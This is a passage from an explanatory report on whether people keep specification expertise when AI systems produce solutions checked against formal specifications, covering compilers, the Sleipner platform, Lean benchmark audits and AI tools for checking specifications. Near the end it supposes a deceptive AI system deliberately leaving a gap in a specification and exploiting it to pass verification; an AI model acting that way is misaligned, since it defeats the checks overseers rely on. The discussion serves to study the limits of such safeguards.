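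Results were less encouraging when workers' skills were further from what the task required. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a trial in which almost 1,000 BCG consultants attempted data science tasks, and those with AI did better. But according to Shen and Tamkin, Wiles and colleagues found that the non-technical consultants' new abilities did not persist without AI, and compared it to an "exoskeleton".

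AI can also teach well when its purpose is to teach. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people working on mathematics problems. Those who received help written by ChatGPT had learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received no help. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* also reported good results from an AI physics tutor that revealed one step at a time.

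Workers' own accounts of learning with AI are mixed. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft. Some said they had learnt new skills with AI, and 37% described doing work that had previously been beyond them. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) drew on interviews about junior developers. Most participants said that learning with AI was shallower, and one felt they would "never be as experienced" as somebody who grew up without it. The Turkish students judged their own learning badly, so neither the favourable nor the unfavourable accounts are a reliable guide.

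The interviews offer one hopeful sign for specification expertise. In 12 of 13 accounts, junior developers no longer needed to ask senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to use. They still asked about project conventions, business rules and the overall design, which are much closer to the question of what a program should do. If AI answers the routine questions, experts may have more time to teach newcomers how to specify, provided the experts have learnt this themselves.

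### When nobody can understand the answer

All these learners could have read the answers. A programmer who pasted in the AI's code had it in front of her, and the two people who asked questions about such code afterwards got the highest scores. Learners lose this option when they can't understand the solution. None of the experiments tested that situation, so any conclusion about it is an inference.

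People who now use AI to understand solutions would lose the most. They could no longer ask why a line of code is there and get an explanation they could follow, and a tutor could not guide them through the solution in steps. People who never look at the answers would lose nothing directly. Since most of the AI users in Liu's second experiment mainly wanted answers, making the answers incomprehensible might change the average person's learning less than expected.

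The difference between an answer people haven't read and one nobody can understand could matter much more to a profession as a whole than to an individual. If a few people understand an answer, they can teach the rest, as Buckmaster did when he phoned Tao. People can also go back to an unread answer if something goes wrong, as they could with AccComp's old files and manual. If nobody can understand the answer, nobody can teach it or learn from it when something goes wrong.

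Newcomers could still attempt problems themselves, and the psychological evidence suggests that they would learn a great deal this way. A checker might help by telling them immediately whether each attempt passed. But there are limits to what they can learn from a verdict alone, since even hints did not help Cunha's Alloy students retain more. The problems that people can solve also may not involve whatever makes the machine's solutions work. For example, an engineer who practised only on solid rods would learn about buckling but might never think about a thin wall wrinkling.

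Incomprehensible answers might have the advantage of being harder to mistake for knowledge. Students who copied readable solutions thought they had learnt the mathematics. Somebody who receives a million lines of unintelligible proof is less likely to think she understands it, and may be more willing to set aside time to practise.

Whether someone can understand an answer also depends on what they already know. A specialist might be able to follow a proof in a month that a newcomer could never follow, because the newcomer hasn't learnt the techniques it uses. If newcomers habitually don't read the answers they could understand, the next generation will be able to understand fewer answers, even if the machines' work gets no harder. Never-skilling could therefore begin long before machines produce anything that today's best experts couldn't understand.

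## Fields that have long used outputs nobody reads

Since the 1950s, programmers have relied on compilers to turn their code into processor instructions they don't read. Chip designers, business planners and schoolchildren later came to rely on work they don't see. If this had ruined their ability to say what they wanted, somebody would probably have noticed. This long experience is the strongest objection to the argument about lost expertise.

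Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects that once AI systems prove their own code correct, programmers will look at that code as rarely as they now look at machine code. Most would not lose a skill they had, because few people can write such proofs by hand. He guesses that a few hundred can, and the proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel of only 8,700 lines, took 20 person-years. In an Anthropic study of how AI was changing software developers' work, some developers worried about losing technical competence or becoming less able to supervise the AI's output, while others welcomed the chance to think at a higher level.

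### A compiler translates a solution that the programmer wrote

A programmer who writes a sorting routine in C has already decided how to sort. She may split the list in half, sort each half and merge them. The compiler turns these steps into machine instructions, which she doesn't read. The translation is the only part she doesn't see, so she can still explain why her method works and when it would fail.

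Under check-based safety, a programmer who wanted a sorting function would write down only what counts as a sorted list. *Djinnlang* (2026) describes a programming language that works this way. The programmer writes constraints, and a compiler turns them into a specification in Dafny, a language that supports machine-checked proofs. A language model then writes the code and the proofs. The specification is the only part that people write and trust. They almost never need to read the code, and they can discard and regenerate it at any time.

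Djinnlang has a safeguard that most specifications lack. The system has to prove that, for each input, exactly one output meets the constraints. Suppose a programmer requires only that the output be in increasing order. For the input 3, 1, 3, the lists "1, 3, 3" and "1" both qualify, as does an empty list, so the proof fails and she learns that she left something out. If she instead asks for the numbers that occur in the input, each listed once, in increasing order, only "1, 3" qualifies. This specification is unambiguous, but it drops one of the 3s, and if the numbers were payments, one of them would not be made. The specification for the pencil-thin steel rod also allowed exactly one design.

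Even with ordinary compilers, somebody occasionally has to know what happens inside. In 2009, a security hole in Linux came from code that followed a pointer to some data and only afterwards checked whether the pointer was empty. The rules of C don't define what happens when a program follows an empty pointer, so a compiler may assume that this never occurs. The compiler therefore deleted the check as unnecessary, and attackers could use the gap to take control of the computer. *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* (Xi Wang and colleagues, 2013) describes a tool that looks for code a compiler might discard in this way. It found 160 new bugs that developers confirmed and fixed. The check was still visible in the Linux source code, so people had to know how compilers work to discover that the running program lacked it.

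Compilers also get more scrutiny than a one-off design could. Millions of programs pass through the same compiler, so many people run into its mistakes, and it is worth having a few specialists study its output and fix the compiler. An AI system's design for one bridge may have only one customer to notice its mistakes.

### Chip designers still picture the circuit

Chip designers moved closer to pure specification in the late 1980s, when software began to choose the logic gates for them. A designer describes how data should move and change at each tick of the chip's clock, and a synthesis tool produces a circuit that behaves this way, perhaps with millions of gates. Nobody reads the whole circuit, but another program usually checks that it is equivalent to the description.

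Designers can still go wrong if they forget what the tool has to build. For example, a designer might write that an output should copy an input whenever an "enable" signal is on, but not say what happens when the signal is off. She may have assumed the output would then be zero. But under the rules of the language, an output that receives no new value keeps its old one, so the tool adds a small memory element called a latch. The circuit matches the description, so the equivalence check passes. Designers watch for unintended latches because they know that keeping a value requires memory. The tools usually print a warning too, which someone could follow without knowing the reason for it.

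Chip design is only a partial precedent for relying on solutions that nobody understands. The description that designers write already settles much of the design, such as which values the chip stores and how many steps a calculation takes. Designers also simulate this description at length before anyone manufactures the chip, because a fault that reaches the factory can delay the chip by months.

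### Calculators and satellite navigation

The evidence on calculators is better, because researchers have compared pupils who used them with pupils who did not. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, as showing that calculators improved pupils' calculation and problem-solving skills.

The original papers are a little less reassuring. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart (1986) found that pupils who used calculators alongside traditional teaching generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills. But in fourth grade, at about age nine or ten, sustained use seemed to hold back average pupils' basic skills. In Aimee Ellington's 2003 analysis, pupils did better when they could also use a calculator in the test. Results were mixed when they could not, though she found no sign of harm overall.

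These pupils were still learning arithmetic from a teacher, and they could understand the result even if they didn't know how the calculator worked. A pupil who gets 3,990 for 19 × 21 can tell she has pressed a wrong key if she knows the answer must be near 400. Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI might differ from earlier tools, which took over storage and calculation but left "the composition of thought" to people. They present this as a hypothesis with little support so far. The meta-analyses also measured how well pupils solved problems, so they provide little evidence about whether pupils could pose one.

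Satellite navigation has a worse record. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot, in which people who habitually used GPS had poorer spatial memory, and heavier users declined more steeply over three years. Only 13 people took the later test, so the evidence for a decline is weak. But a driver who can no longer find her own way can still type in an address, because naming a destination takes hardly any knowledge of the roads. So she could lose the skill of finding a route and keep most of the skill of specifying where to go. She would be worse at noticing a mistake, though. If she picks the wrong one of two towns with the same name, she may not realise until she arrives, whereas a driver who knows the area would realise after a few turns.

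### Planners who need to know why

Businesses use optimisation software to schedule staff, route lorries and choose warehouse sites. A planner states what to minimise and which limits to respect, and a program called a solver searches for the best plan, often in millions of steps that nobody follows. Optimisation resembles check-based safety more closely than compilers do, because the planner specifies only what a good plan must achieve.

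Arthur Geoffrion, who worked on such methods at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued in *The Purpose of Mathematical Programming is Insight, Not Numbers* (1976) that anyone using a solver for a strategic decision must know why its plan is optimal. His main reason was that no single model is exactly right. The planner has a family of imperfect models, with different assumptions, aims and data, and needs to know how the best plan changes across the family. He also thought that without an intuitive explanation of the results, people could accept a model's validity only as "an act of faith".

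His example was a manufacturer with one factory in California, about 130 groups of customers across the United States, and about 65 possible warehouse sites. The full model had over 1,400 yes-or-no variables, and its best plan used 24 warehouses. To find out why, Geoffrion built a much simpler model. Suppose customers are spread evenly and demand $\rho$ hundredweight of goods per square mile. Each warehouse has a fixed cost of $f$ dollars, and deliveries cost $t$ dollars per hundredweight per mile. If a warehouse sits at the centre of a circle of $a$ square miles, its average delivery distance is about $0.376\sqrt{a}$ miles, so the cost per square mile is

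$$\frac{f}{a} + 0.376\,\rho t\sqrt{a}.$$

A larger circle spreads the fixed cost over more customers but makes the deliveries longer. The cost is lowest when

$$a^* \approx 3.05\left(\frac{f}{\rho t}\right)^{2/3}.$$

The best number of warehouses therefore grows with the two-thirds power of the delivery cost. If deliveries become 13% more expensive, the number should rise by about 8.5%. In one data set, the simple model predicted an increase from 26 warehouses to 28.2, and the full model gave 28. The simple model predicted the number itself poorly, giving about 41 warehouses where the full model gave 24. But it showed how the number responds to changes, which is useful to a planner who isn't sure of her data.

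A second simple model, which included the factory, led Geoffrion to a less obvious conclusion, that the average cost of shipping goods from the factory to the warehouses should barely affect how many warehouses to use. He tested this by halving all of these freight rates in the full model, and the best number jumped from 24 to 28. But he realised that halving the rates had also halved the differences between them. When he instead subtracted the same amount from every rate, the number rose by only one. The best number therefore depended much more on how rates differed between sites than on their average.

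A planner who knows this can specify the next problem better. She will take care to get the differences between sites right, and she can tolerate an error that shifts every rate by the same amount. Somebody who had seen only the number 24 would have no reason to do either. Geoffrion learned this by changing the solver's inputs and explaining what happened, not by following its steps. People can therefore understand a solution without being able to find it themselves.

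His evidence was one study and his own experience, and he limited the claim to strategic decisions. An airline that schedules its crews with the same model every day might manage well without asking why each schedule is best. He also did not compare planners who had these insights with planners who lacked them.

Research suggests that expert modellers think about later stages of the work while they are still writing down the problem. In Willemain's *Model Formulation* (1995), twelve skilled analysts thought aloud during hour-long exercises in formulating models. They kept switching between the model's structure and other matters, especially how good the model was. In Tako and Robinson's *Model development in discrete-event simulation and system dynamics*, ten experts thought aloud while building simulation models, and they also moved back and forth between activities. An expert judging a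 draft model presumably imagines what it would produce, and may have learnt to do so from earlier models. But neither study compared experts who understood earlier solutions with people who had seen only the answers, so they don't show where this ability comes from.

### The platform that passed its checks

Engineers on the Norwegian gas platform Sleipner A relied on computed results without independently estimating what they should be. The platform's concrete base was 110 m high and had a cluster of 24 hollow cells. On 23 August 1991, a crew was lowering the base into a fjord to prepare it for its deck when a wall failed and water rushed in. The base sank about 18 minutes later. All 22 people on board escaped, but *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the total loss at about $700 million.

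The wall belonged to a "tricell", a small triangular gap between the large cells. Tricells were open at the top and filled with water, so their walls had to resist its pressure. The designers had calculated the forces by finite element analysis, which divides a structure into many small pieces and works out the forces on each. Oil & Gas Journal's *STATOIL CITES DESIGN ERRORS IN SLEIPNER STRUCTURE LOSS* (1991) summarised the inquiry by Statoil, the field's operator. The analysis used 23,000 pieces. For the failed area, it gave only 53% of the correct shear force, the force that tends to make one part of a wall slide past the next.

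One line of arithmetic would have exposed this error. A wall of span $L$ under an even pressure $p$ passes half of its load to each end, so the shear force there, for each metre of the wall's height, is

$$V = \frac{pL}{2}.$$

*The Sleipner Incident* (2016), published by NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, reconstructs a simplified tricell and points out that this hand calculation gives the shear exactly. The reconstruction implies a span of 5 m. The wall failed under about 65 m of water, where the pressure is 0.65 MPa, so $V$ is about 1.6 million newtons per metre, or the weight of about 165 tonnes. A result that was 53% of the true shear would leave out nearly 80 of those tonnes. According to NAFEMS, the engineers do not appear to have made such a check.

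Even correct force calculations might not have saved the platform. The designers estimated the wall's strength with a formula from the 1977 Norwegian concrete code. Collins and Vecchio, whom the design firm hired after the accident, found that this formula predicted failure under 120 m of water, almost twice the depth at which the wall failed. The wall needed to withstand 105 m to have a proper safety margin, so on these figures it would have passed the code's check even with the correct forces. Statoil's inquiry also concluded that correct forces would not have led to a correct design, though its reason was that the joint between the walls needed a separate analysis. The steel bars across the joint were also too short. Making them about half a metre longer would have let the wall withstand another 20 m of water, enough to survive the planned depth but not to provide the full margin.

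The model, the check and the engineers' judgment were therefore each partly at fault. The strength formula most resembles a faulty specification, because it defined what counted as strong enough. The missing hand calculation might not have led the engineers to correct the formula, but it would have shown a shear force almost twice the computer's figure, which would have given them a reason to look closely at that wall.

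The engineers checked some results by hand, but the software chose which ones. It examined several thousand locations under several hundred combinations of load and identified the critical places for them to inspect. Because it underestimated the force and overestimated the strength, it did not flag the ends of the tricell walls. Expensive and very formal quality assurance also missed the error. People who use check-based safety could repeat this mistake if they let a machine choose which of its outputs they check.

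Yet engineers could still design a platform like Sleipner by hand. Correcting the software would have taken too long, so they designed the replacement with the slide-rule methods used for the first platforms of this type 20 years earlier. By the time the corrected computer results arrived, they had finished the design and builders had completed most of the structure. Sleipner is therefore weak evidence for deskilling, because people can stop using a skill without losing it. But the recovery depended on that skill, so a profession that had only ever designed platforms by computer could not have recovered this way.

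The same error had entered the design of Shell's Draugen platform, which was under construction. *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018), a history from the Norwegian Petroleum Museum, recounts that the builder warned Shell on the day of the sinking. Work on the base stopped while Shell's own engineers and outside experts repeated the analysis, which took about three months. Their answers agreed with the builder's full-scale tests, and construction resumed. From then on, Shell's manager for the base found it necessary to have independent experts test every important conclusion. The checks worked because several groups understood how such a structure carries its load.

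### Comparing the cases

The table gives rough judgements about each case. Users depend more on someone else who understands the result when they understand it less themselves and when a bad specification takes longer to detect.

| Case | Who still understands the solutions? | How soon does a bad specification show? | Is the class of problems stable? | Does the user understand the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
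| Compilers | Programmers understand their source code, and specialists the machine code | Often within minutes, though security faults may stay hidden for years | Mostly, since languages change slowly | Yes, as source code |
| Chip synthesis | Designers understand the main structure, and toolmakers the methods | Often in simulation, otherwise months later in a finished chip | Fairly | Mostly |
| Optimisation solvers | Planners who investigate, and specialists | Within days for a staff rota, possibly years for a warehouse network | Yes for routine work, less so for strategy | They see the plan but may not know why it is best |
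| Calculators | Teachers and most adults | At once, if the pupil makes an estimate | Yes | Yes |
| Satellite navigation | People who know the area | During the journey | Yes | Yes, as a route on a map |
| Sleipner A | Engineers who could still design by hand | When the base sank, after about three years of design and construction | Apparently, since earlier platforms had stood | They saw the forces but had no independent estimate of them |

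The objection is strongest for calculators and compilers, whose users understand the result. Optimisation shows that users can understand a result without following the method, but also that they may not try to. None of the cases covers a whole field where nobody understands the solutions, so none directly tests the situation that check-based safety might create.

### When losing skill at solving does no harm

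People can probably lose the skill of finding a solution and still write good specifications if they understand why the solution works. Geoffrion could not have searched all those combinations of warehouses by hand, but he knew which costs the best plan balanced against each other, which is most of what a specification writer needs to learn from a solution.

People who don't understand the solutions may still write good specifications if they discover flaws quickly and with little harm, and if the problems change little. If a delivery plan leaves drivers no time for lunch, they will complain on the first day, and the planner can add a lunch break to every later specification. After enough corrections, her list of requirements may be better than any she could have worked out in advance. AccComp's accountants had neither advantage, since their mistakes took months to surface and tax law kept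 changing.

Such a list will sometimes fail, and then someone who understands the solutions has to step in. Compiler specialists did this for the deleted safety checks, and structural engineers did it for Draugen. There can be few such people as long as the rest of the field can find them and has reason to call them. According to NAFEMS, the engineer Henry Petroski suggested that major bridge failures occur about 30 years apart because one generation of engineers fails to pass on what it knows to the next. The pattern is based on a few famous accidents, but it gives reason to worry about whether a small group of experts can keep replacing itself.

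These conditions also affect how much we can learn from the studies of other skills. A doctor who gets worse at spotting polyps may be no worse at deciding what a screening programme should achieve, because she still understands what a polyp is and why finding one matters. Programmers who learnt Trio with AI had trouble finding faults, and this result is more relevant, because somebody who can't tell why a program fails will struggle to write the requirement that would have prevented the failure.

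### Designs unlike any before

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a circuit designed by a program that repeatedly varied and recombined the best of many designs. The circuit used a small area of a reprogrammable chip and had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one without a clock to measure time. After thousands of rounds, the program found a circuit that did this perfectly, but nobody could say how. It worked less well when Thompson disabled some parts that had no visible connection to the output. It also performed worse on another area of the same chip, and it was reliable only over roughly the range of temperatures at which it had evolved.

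A conventional digital circuit works on any chip of the same type and across a wide range of temperatures, so an engineer ordering one may not think to ask for these properties. Thompson had deliberately removed the design rules that normally guarantee them. Specifications in every field probably leave out properties that familiar solutions have automatically, and people won't learn from those solutions to add the missing requirements when a machine finds something different. A stable class of problems is therefore less useful than it seems, because the old requirements may no longer be enough if the solutions change.

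Thompson got feedback quickly, because he could move the circuit or warm the chip and watch it fail. In later work he evolved circuits on several chips at different temperatures at once. People could often test AI-designed materials, antennas and small electronic parts just as quickly. Medicines would take longer, although some effects show quickly. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s and still do not fully understand how they work, but they can see within minutes whether a patient is asleep. Thalidomide's harm took years to identify. It went on sale in West Germany as a sedative in 1957, and doctors did not establish until 1961 that it caused severe birth defects. Regulators later required tests for such harm, so people improved the specification without fully understanding the drug, but only after thousands of children had suffered.

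A bad specification for a large structure or power grid may go unnoticed for decades, until the conditions that expose it occur. A bad specification for a mathematical proof may never cause a physical failure. The repaired Navier–Stokes statement stayed wrong for ten months, until people examined it closely. A mathematician can safely use a theorem without understanding its proof if she understands the statement, much as a pupil can use a calculator's answer to a multiplication problem. But she can't learn from the statement alone which assumptions the proof really needs or what to ask next.

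Novel AI outputs therefore meet these conditions best where people can test them easily and widely before relying on them, and worst where harm is rare, delayed or hard to see. For now, such fields also have experts who could step in, like the engineers who redesigned Sleipner. Compiler specialists remained partly because machine code, though tedious to read, never became impossible to understand. The same may not be true of AI systems' solutions.

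## Whether machines can write and check the specifications

The argument about lost expertise assumes that machines will not come to write and check specifications as well as experts do. If they did, people could lose the skill without much harm. Machines already do part of the work. *Formal Conjectures* reports that contributors wrote the collection's early statements entirely by hand, but that most recent submissions involve AI tools and reviewers increasingly use AI to check them.

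### Ways to test a specification

People can test a definition on cases where they already know the answer. A contributor to Formal Conjectures tried to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as $x^2+x+1$. But in Lean, every polynomial has a coefficient for every power of $x$, and those above its highest power are 0, which is even, so no polynomial could meet the definition. Checking in Lean that $x^2+x+1$ qualifies would have revealed the mistake at once. The collection now includes 2,144 such tests.

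A prover can also try to disprove a statement as well as prove it. One open problem concerns two sets of whole numbers from 1 to $N$, each with at least $N^{0.49}$ members. The question is whether adding a number from one set to a number from the other must sometimes give a composite number. The Lean version covered every $N$ from 1 upwards, although the original problem was only about large $N$. The Lean version was false, because if $N=1$, both sets are $\{1\}$ and the only sum is 2, which is prime.

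A quick disproof or a suspiciously easy proof often means that the statement is faulty. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence of a fault. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements and ran two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but one solved only three of the corrected versions and the other only two.

Another test is whether all the assumptions can hold at once. If they can't, any conclusion follows from them. An early statement in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, required $N$ to be the smallest period of a sequence by assuming that the sequence did not repeat after any smaller number of steps. But every sequence repeats after zero steps, so no sequence could satisfy the assumption, and a solver could "prove" the theorem without doing any combinatorics.

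Adding a bug to a program can reveal that its specification is too weak. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a program that should return the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, counting positions from 0, the answer is 1. A version with a deliberate bug stops searching too soon and returns −1. If the specification accepts this answer, it needs another condition. One can also put an error in the specification, such as changing "at least" to "more than", to test whether a reviewer objects.

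Finally, a model can translate a specification back into plain language. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should remove the first item from a list. Translated back, its formal contract required the program to return everything except the last item. The mismatch is obvious in English, though it was only a small slip in the formula. The tool hides the original request from the translating model, because a model that has seen the request might misread the formula as matching it.

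The specification for the pencil-thin steel rod would have passed most of these tests. Its requirements were consistent, a solution existed, and a back-translation would have matched the engineer's words exactly, because she had asked only for a limit on stress. To catch the missing buckling requirement, she would have needed to test the specification on a slender rod that she already knew would buckle.

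### What went wrong in 291 formal statements

By November 2026, Formal Conjectures contained 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 were open problems, 2,923 solved problems and 2,994 supporting statements such as tests. Its contributors had fixed 291 misformalizations, which the paper sorts into three levels by where the mistake arose.

| Level | Type of error | Fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation: the informal statement was accurate and explicit | Syntactic | 9 (3%) | A misplaced bracket changes what an expression means |
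| | Semantic | 103 (35%) | "All coefficients are odd" includes the zeros above the highest power |
| | Misrepresentation | 140 (48%) | The formal version drops a condition that the text includes |
| Underspecified: the informal statement left out a detail | Implicit conventions | 23 (8%) | The problem was meant only for large $N$ |
| Source: the informal statement was not as intended | Reporting | 15 (5%) | "At most" disappears when a later paper repeats the problem |
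| | Mathematical | 1 (0.3%) | Erdős problem 728 has trivial solutions |

About 87% of the errors were in the translation. For these, the text contained what the formalizer needed, so a machine that compared the text with its formalization carefully enough could find the mistake without knowing what the author had privately intended. Correcting the other 39 errors required knowledge from outside the text. *Formal Conjectures* notes that this is harder for a Lean expert who doesn't know the subject.

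The share of such errors may be larger than 13%, because the table counts only the ones that people found and fixed. A condition missing from the formal version is easy to spot if the text includes it, but if the text omits it too, comparing the two versions won't reveal the error.

The collection uses both machines and people to check its statements. AlphaProof runs on new submissions before maintainers accept them, and Lean experts who know the relevant mathematics must review every contribution. Afterwards, provers regularly try to prove and disprove statements across the collection. People inspect the results, which mostly reveal misformalizations. If a prover settles an open problem, someone checks that it settled the intended one.

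This procedure still misses errors. An audit of 100 statements chosen at random from an early frozen version, excluding open problems, found that 14 were unfaithful. Seven had become slightly different problems that were still valid and at least as hard, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. Given the sample size, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 22%, or higher if the auditors overlooked some faults. The three weakened statements matter most for check-based safety because a solver could exploit them.

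### Faults that a program can certify

Older collections had less careful review. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran their automatic checkers on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, which contain 10,318 statements in total. The checkers raised 4,833 warnings and certified 398 faults, or about four for every 100 statements. Many statements appear in several versions and one statement can trigger several warnings, so these figures are not error rates in the usual sense.

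Half of the 398 certified faults arose because files in a benchmark called ProverBench declared problems as axioms. Lean accepts axioms as true without proof, so a solver could cite the problem as its own solution. In FormalMath, the largest benchmark, the checkers certified 141 faults among 5,560 statements, or 2.5%.

Nearly 60% of the warnings concerned division and subtraction. In Lean, dividing by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 if both are natural numbers. A formula that looks like ordinary arithmetic can therefore mean something else. Many of these warnings are harmless, because another part of the statement already rules out such cases.

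Programs like these would probably have missed most of the 14 unfaithful statements in the Formal Conjectures sample, which were good mathematics but differed in meaning from the source. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also asked language models to compare meanings on 92 problems with known errors. GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct, so a human reviewer would have had to dismiss about three false alarms for each real error. OpenAI has released several stronger models since then, so this result is a poor guide to what the best systems can do now.

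### Newer models compare meanings well

Amster and colleagues tested a more careful method, in which one model translates the formal version back into English and another compares the translation with the request. They used 3,234 pairs of a request and a formal version in four languages. They had introduced errors into some of the requests and some of the formal versions, and had rewritten about a thousand of the formal versions without changing their meaning, so that a model couldn't score well just by detecting edits. On Lean statements, the method caught 88.4% of the unfaithful pairs and accepted about 87% of the faithful ones.

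Suppose a collection has 1,000 statements and 14% are unfaithful, as in the Formal Conjectures audit. At these rates, the method would flag 124 of the 140 unfaithful statements and 108 of the 860 faithful ones. People would have to examine 232 statements, just over half of them unfaithful. Of the 768 statements it didn't flag, 16 would be unfaithful, or about 2%. Current AI could do better, since Amster and colleagues used two of Anthropic's smaller and older models. When they tried several judges in a version of the tool that also showed the judge the formula, stronger judges gained less from the translation, and the strongest did about as well without it.

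Real errors are probably harder to notice than the ones in the test, but the calculation assumes they are equally easy. Among the damaged Lean statements, 44% were simply the opposite of the original. More importantly, Amster and colleagues always supplied a correct request or one they had deliberately altered, so the models never had to notice something everybody had forgotten to ask for. The volunteers in the capture-the-flag experiments scored much worse, but they had to judge whether a rule would achieve its purpose, while these models only had to decide whether two descriptions matched.

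*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports on an audit in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, diagnosed the faults in a benchmark of verified programs. Claude attributed 48 of 80 flawed reference specifications to pitfalls in writing Lean. In 15 problems, the specification used "$P$ and $Q$" instead of "if $P$, then $Q$". For example, "if the list is empty, return 0" becomes "the list is empty and the output is 0", which no program can satisfy when the list isn't empty. The other errors were semantic, most commonly misreadings of the task description (21 cases). These results show what faults a model can find, but because the diagnoses are Claude's own, they don't measure how many it missed.

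### Three false statements that survived AI review

In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) describe a case where AI review failed. They spent about 500 hours supervising Claude Opus 4.5 as it translated a large part of statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well a program can learn from limited data, into about 30,000 lines of Lean. They designed the overall proofs, and the model filled in the details. Three false statements survived several rounds of the model's own review.

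One of them used the area of a rectangle as an upper limit for the area under a curve. This works if the curve only falls and the rectangle is as tall as its starting point. But the curve in question could also rise. For the line $f(x)=x$ between 0 and 1, the rectangle has height 0 and no area, while the area under the line is

$$\int_0^1 x\,dx = \tfrac12.$$

The model kept reporting that its proof was incomplete and proposed larger and larger changes to the argument's structure, but it did not question the statement it was trying to prove. The researchers discovered that the statement was false by constructing counterexamples. They now recommend that a person review every target statement before a machine tries to prove it, and recheck the statement if proof attempts keep failing.

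In these three cases the statements were false, so the model could not complete a proof that the checker would accept. The errors wasted time but did not give anyone false confidence. A statement that was true but too weak would have been more dangerous, because the model could have proved it and continued without exposing the error.

Newer systems have automated some of what the researchers did by hand. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes some of the same researchers, describes a system of GPT-5.5 agents that turns research papers into Lean. One agent compares the main theorems with the intended ones and cannot edit them. Another checks for simple counterexamples to a step before trying to prove it. Agents of this second kind disproved two proposed inequalities by substituting values that reduced one to $1 \le 0$ and the other to $4/3 \le 2/3$.

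They also found a theorem that was too easy to satisfy. It gave an upper bound for a sum of infinitely many terms, but Lean assigns the value 0 to such a sum if it grows without limit. The bound therefore held even when the total was infinite, until the system added the condition that it be finite. A mathematician reading the theorem would probably have assumed this condition without noticing that it was missing.

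The system formalized all seven target theorems from two papers without human help during its runs. This is good evidence that machines can also find counterexamples and notice missing conditions. However, people had supplied the theorems and the papers containing the proofs. The reviewing agent could therefore compare the Lean code with a trusted statement, which somebody writing the first specification for a new problem doesn't have.

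### When one model writes the specification and the solution

When two people write the specification and the program separately, they can catch some of each other's mistakes. If only the specification writer misreads a request, the program will usually fail the check, and somebody will investigate. If both misread it in the same way, the program will pass.

Suppose each misreads a request 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will misread it in 1% of cases. More generally, if $p$ is the error rate and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

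$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.1$ and a correlation of 0.5, this is 5.5%. If one model does both jobs and always repeats its own misreadings, it is 10%, and the check catches none of them.

*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) describes Dubray's audit of the payment software in a working restaurant system. The software has to keep the till, the card terminal and the payment processor in agreement. In part of the audit, the code ran against an emulator, a program that imitated another part of the system. This test could not detect one fault because the code and the emulator contained the same misreading.

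Drafting several specifications and choosing the most common one doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Dai and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen3.6-Flash, to specify the list task 30 times. Five specifications were correct, but eight made the same mistake of always allowing −1 as an answer, so the most common one was wrong. They cite research that found different models also tend to make correlated errors, so using another company's AI as the reviewer may help less than people hope.

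They tried to break this correlation by having the model write each specification twice, in two specially built languages. The languages can express the same ideas, but the formulas have different structures, so the model can't reuse the pattern of its first answer. A program accepts the specification only if it can prove that the two versions are equivalent. The accepted specifications that allowed all the known correct answers rejected 98.6% of buggy programs in one set of exercises and 96.2% in another, compared with 92.8% and 78.3% for the best alternative method. These were short programming exercises with known answers, and nobody has shown that the method works for a specification with thousands of parts.

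An independent solver also does not protect against a specification that is merely too weak. A correct program for the list task passes the version that always allows −1, so the weakness goes unnoticed. It does harm only later, when an incorrect program passes too. To find such gaps, people have to test the specification with buggy programs or other bad examples, which they must be able to recognise as bad.

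A model that writes a specification for existing code may also fit the specification to the code instead of the request. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) studied this risk with 1,403 human-written programs, some correct and some not. If the code is wrong, a specification faithful to the request should make verification fail, but one fitted to the code will let it pass. The cause of a failure can also be hard to find. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that when one process generates the specification, the code and the proof, a failure could come from any of them.

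A deceptive system could also leave a gap in the specification on purpose and then produce a solution that exploits it. The proof would be valid, and a back-translation would match the users' request if they hadn't thought to mention the missing condition. People therefore lose much of the benefit of check-based safety if the system that finds the solution also writes the specification.

It is harder to shape a specification to suit a solution when the specification is written first. In 2026, Levent Alpöge used an AI model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomial functions. Formal Conjectures already contained a statement of the conjecture, so nobody could have shaped it to suit the counterexample, and a formal proof against that statement confirmed his result. Famous conjectures can be stated in advance because people have agreed for years on what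 they mean, but a company ordering a new control system would have to write most of its specification from scratch.

### How much must a person know to confirm the intent?

A machine can compare a specification with a written request, earlier specifications or records of what people have preferred. But a request can be incomplete, and past preferences may not cover a new situation. Somebody therefore has to confirm that the specification describes what people want, though that person may not need to be an expert.

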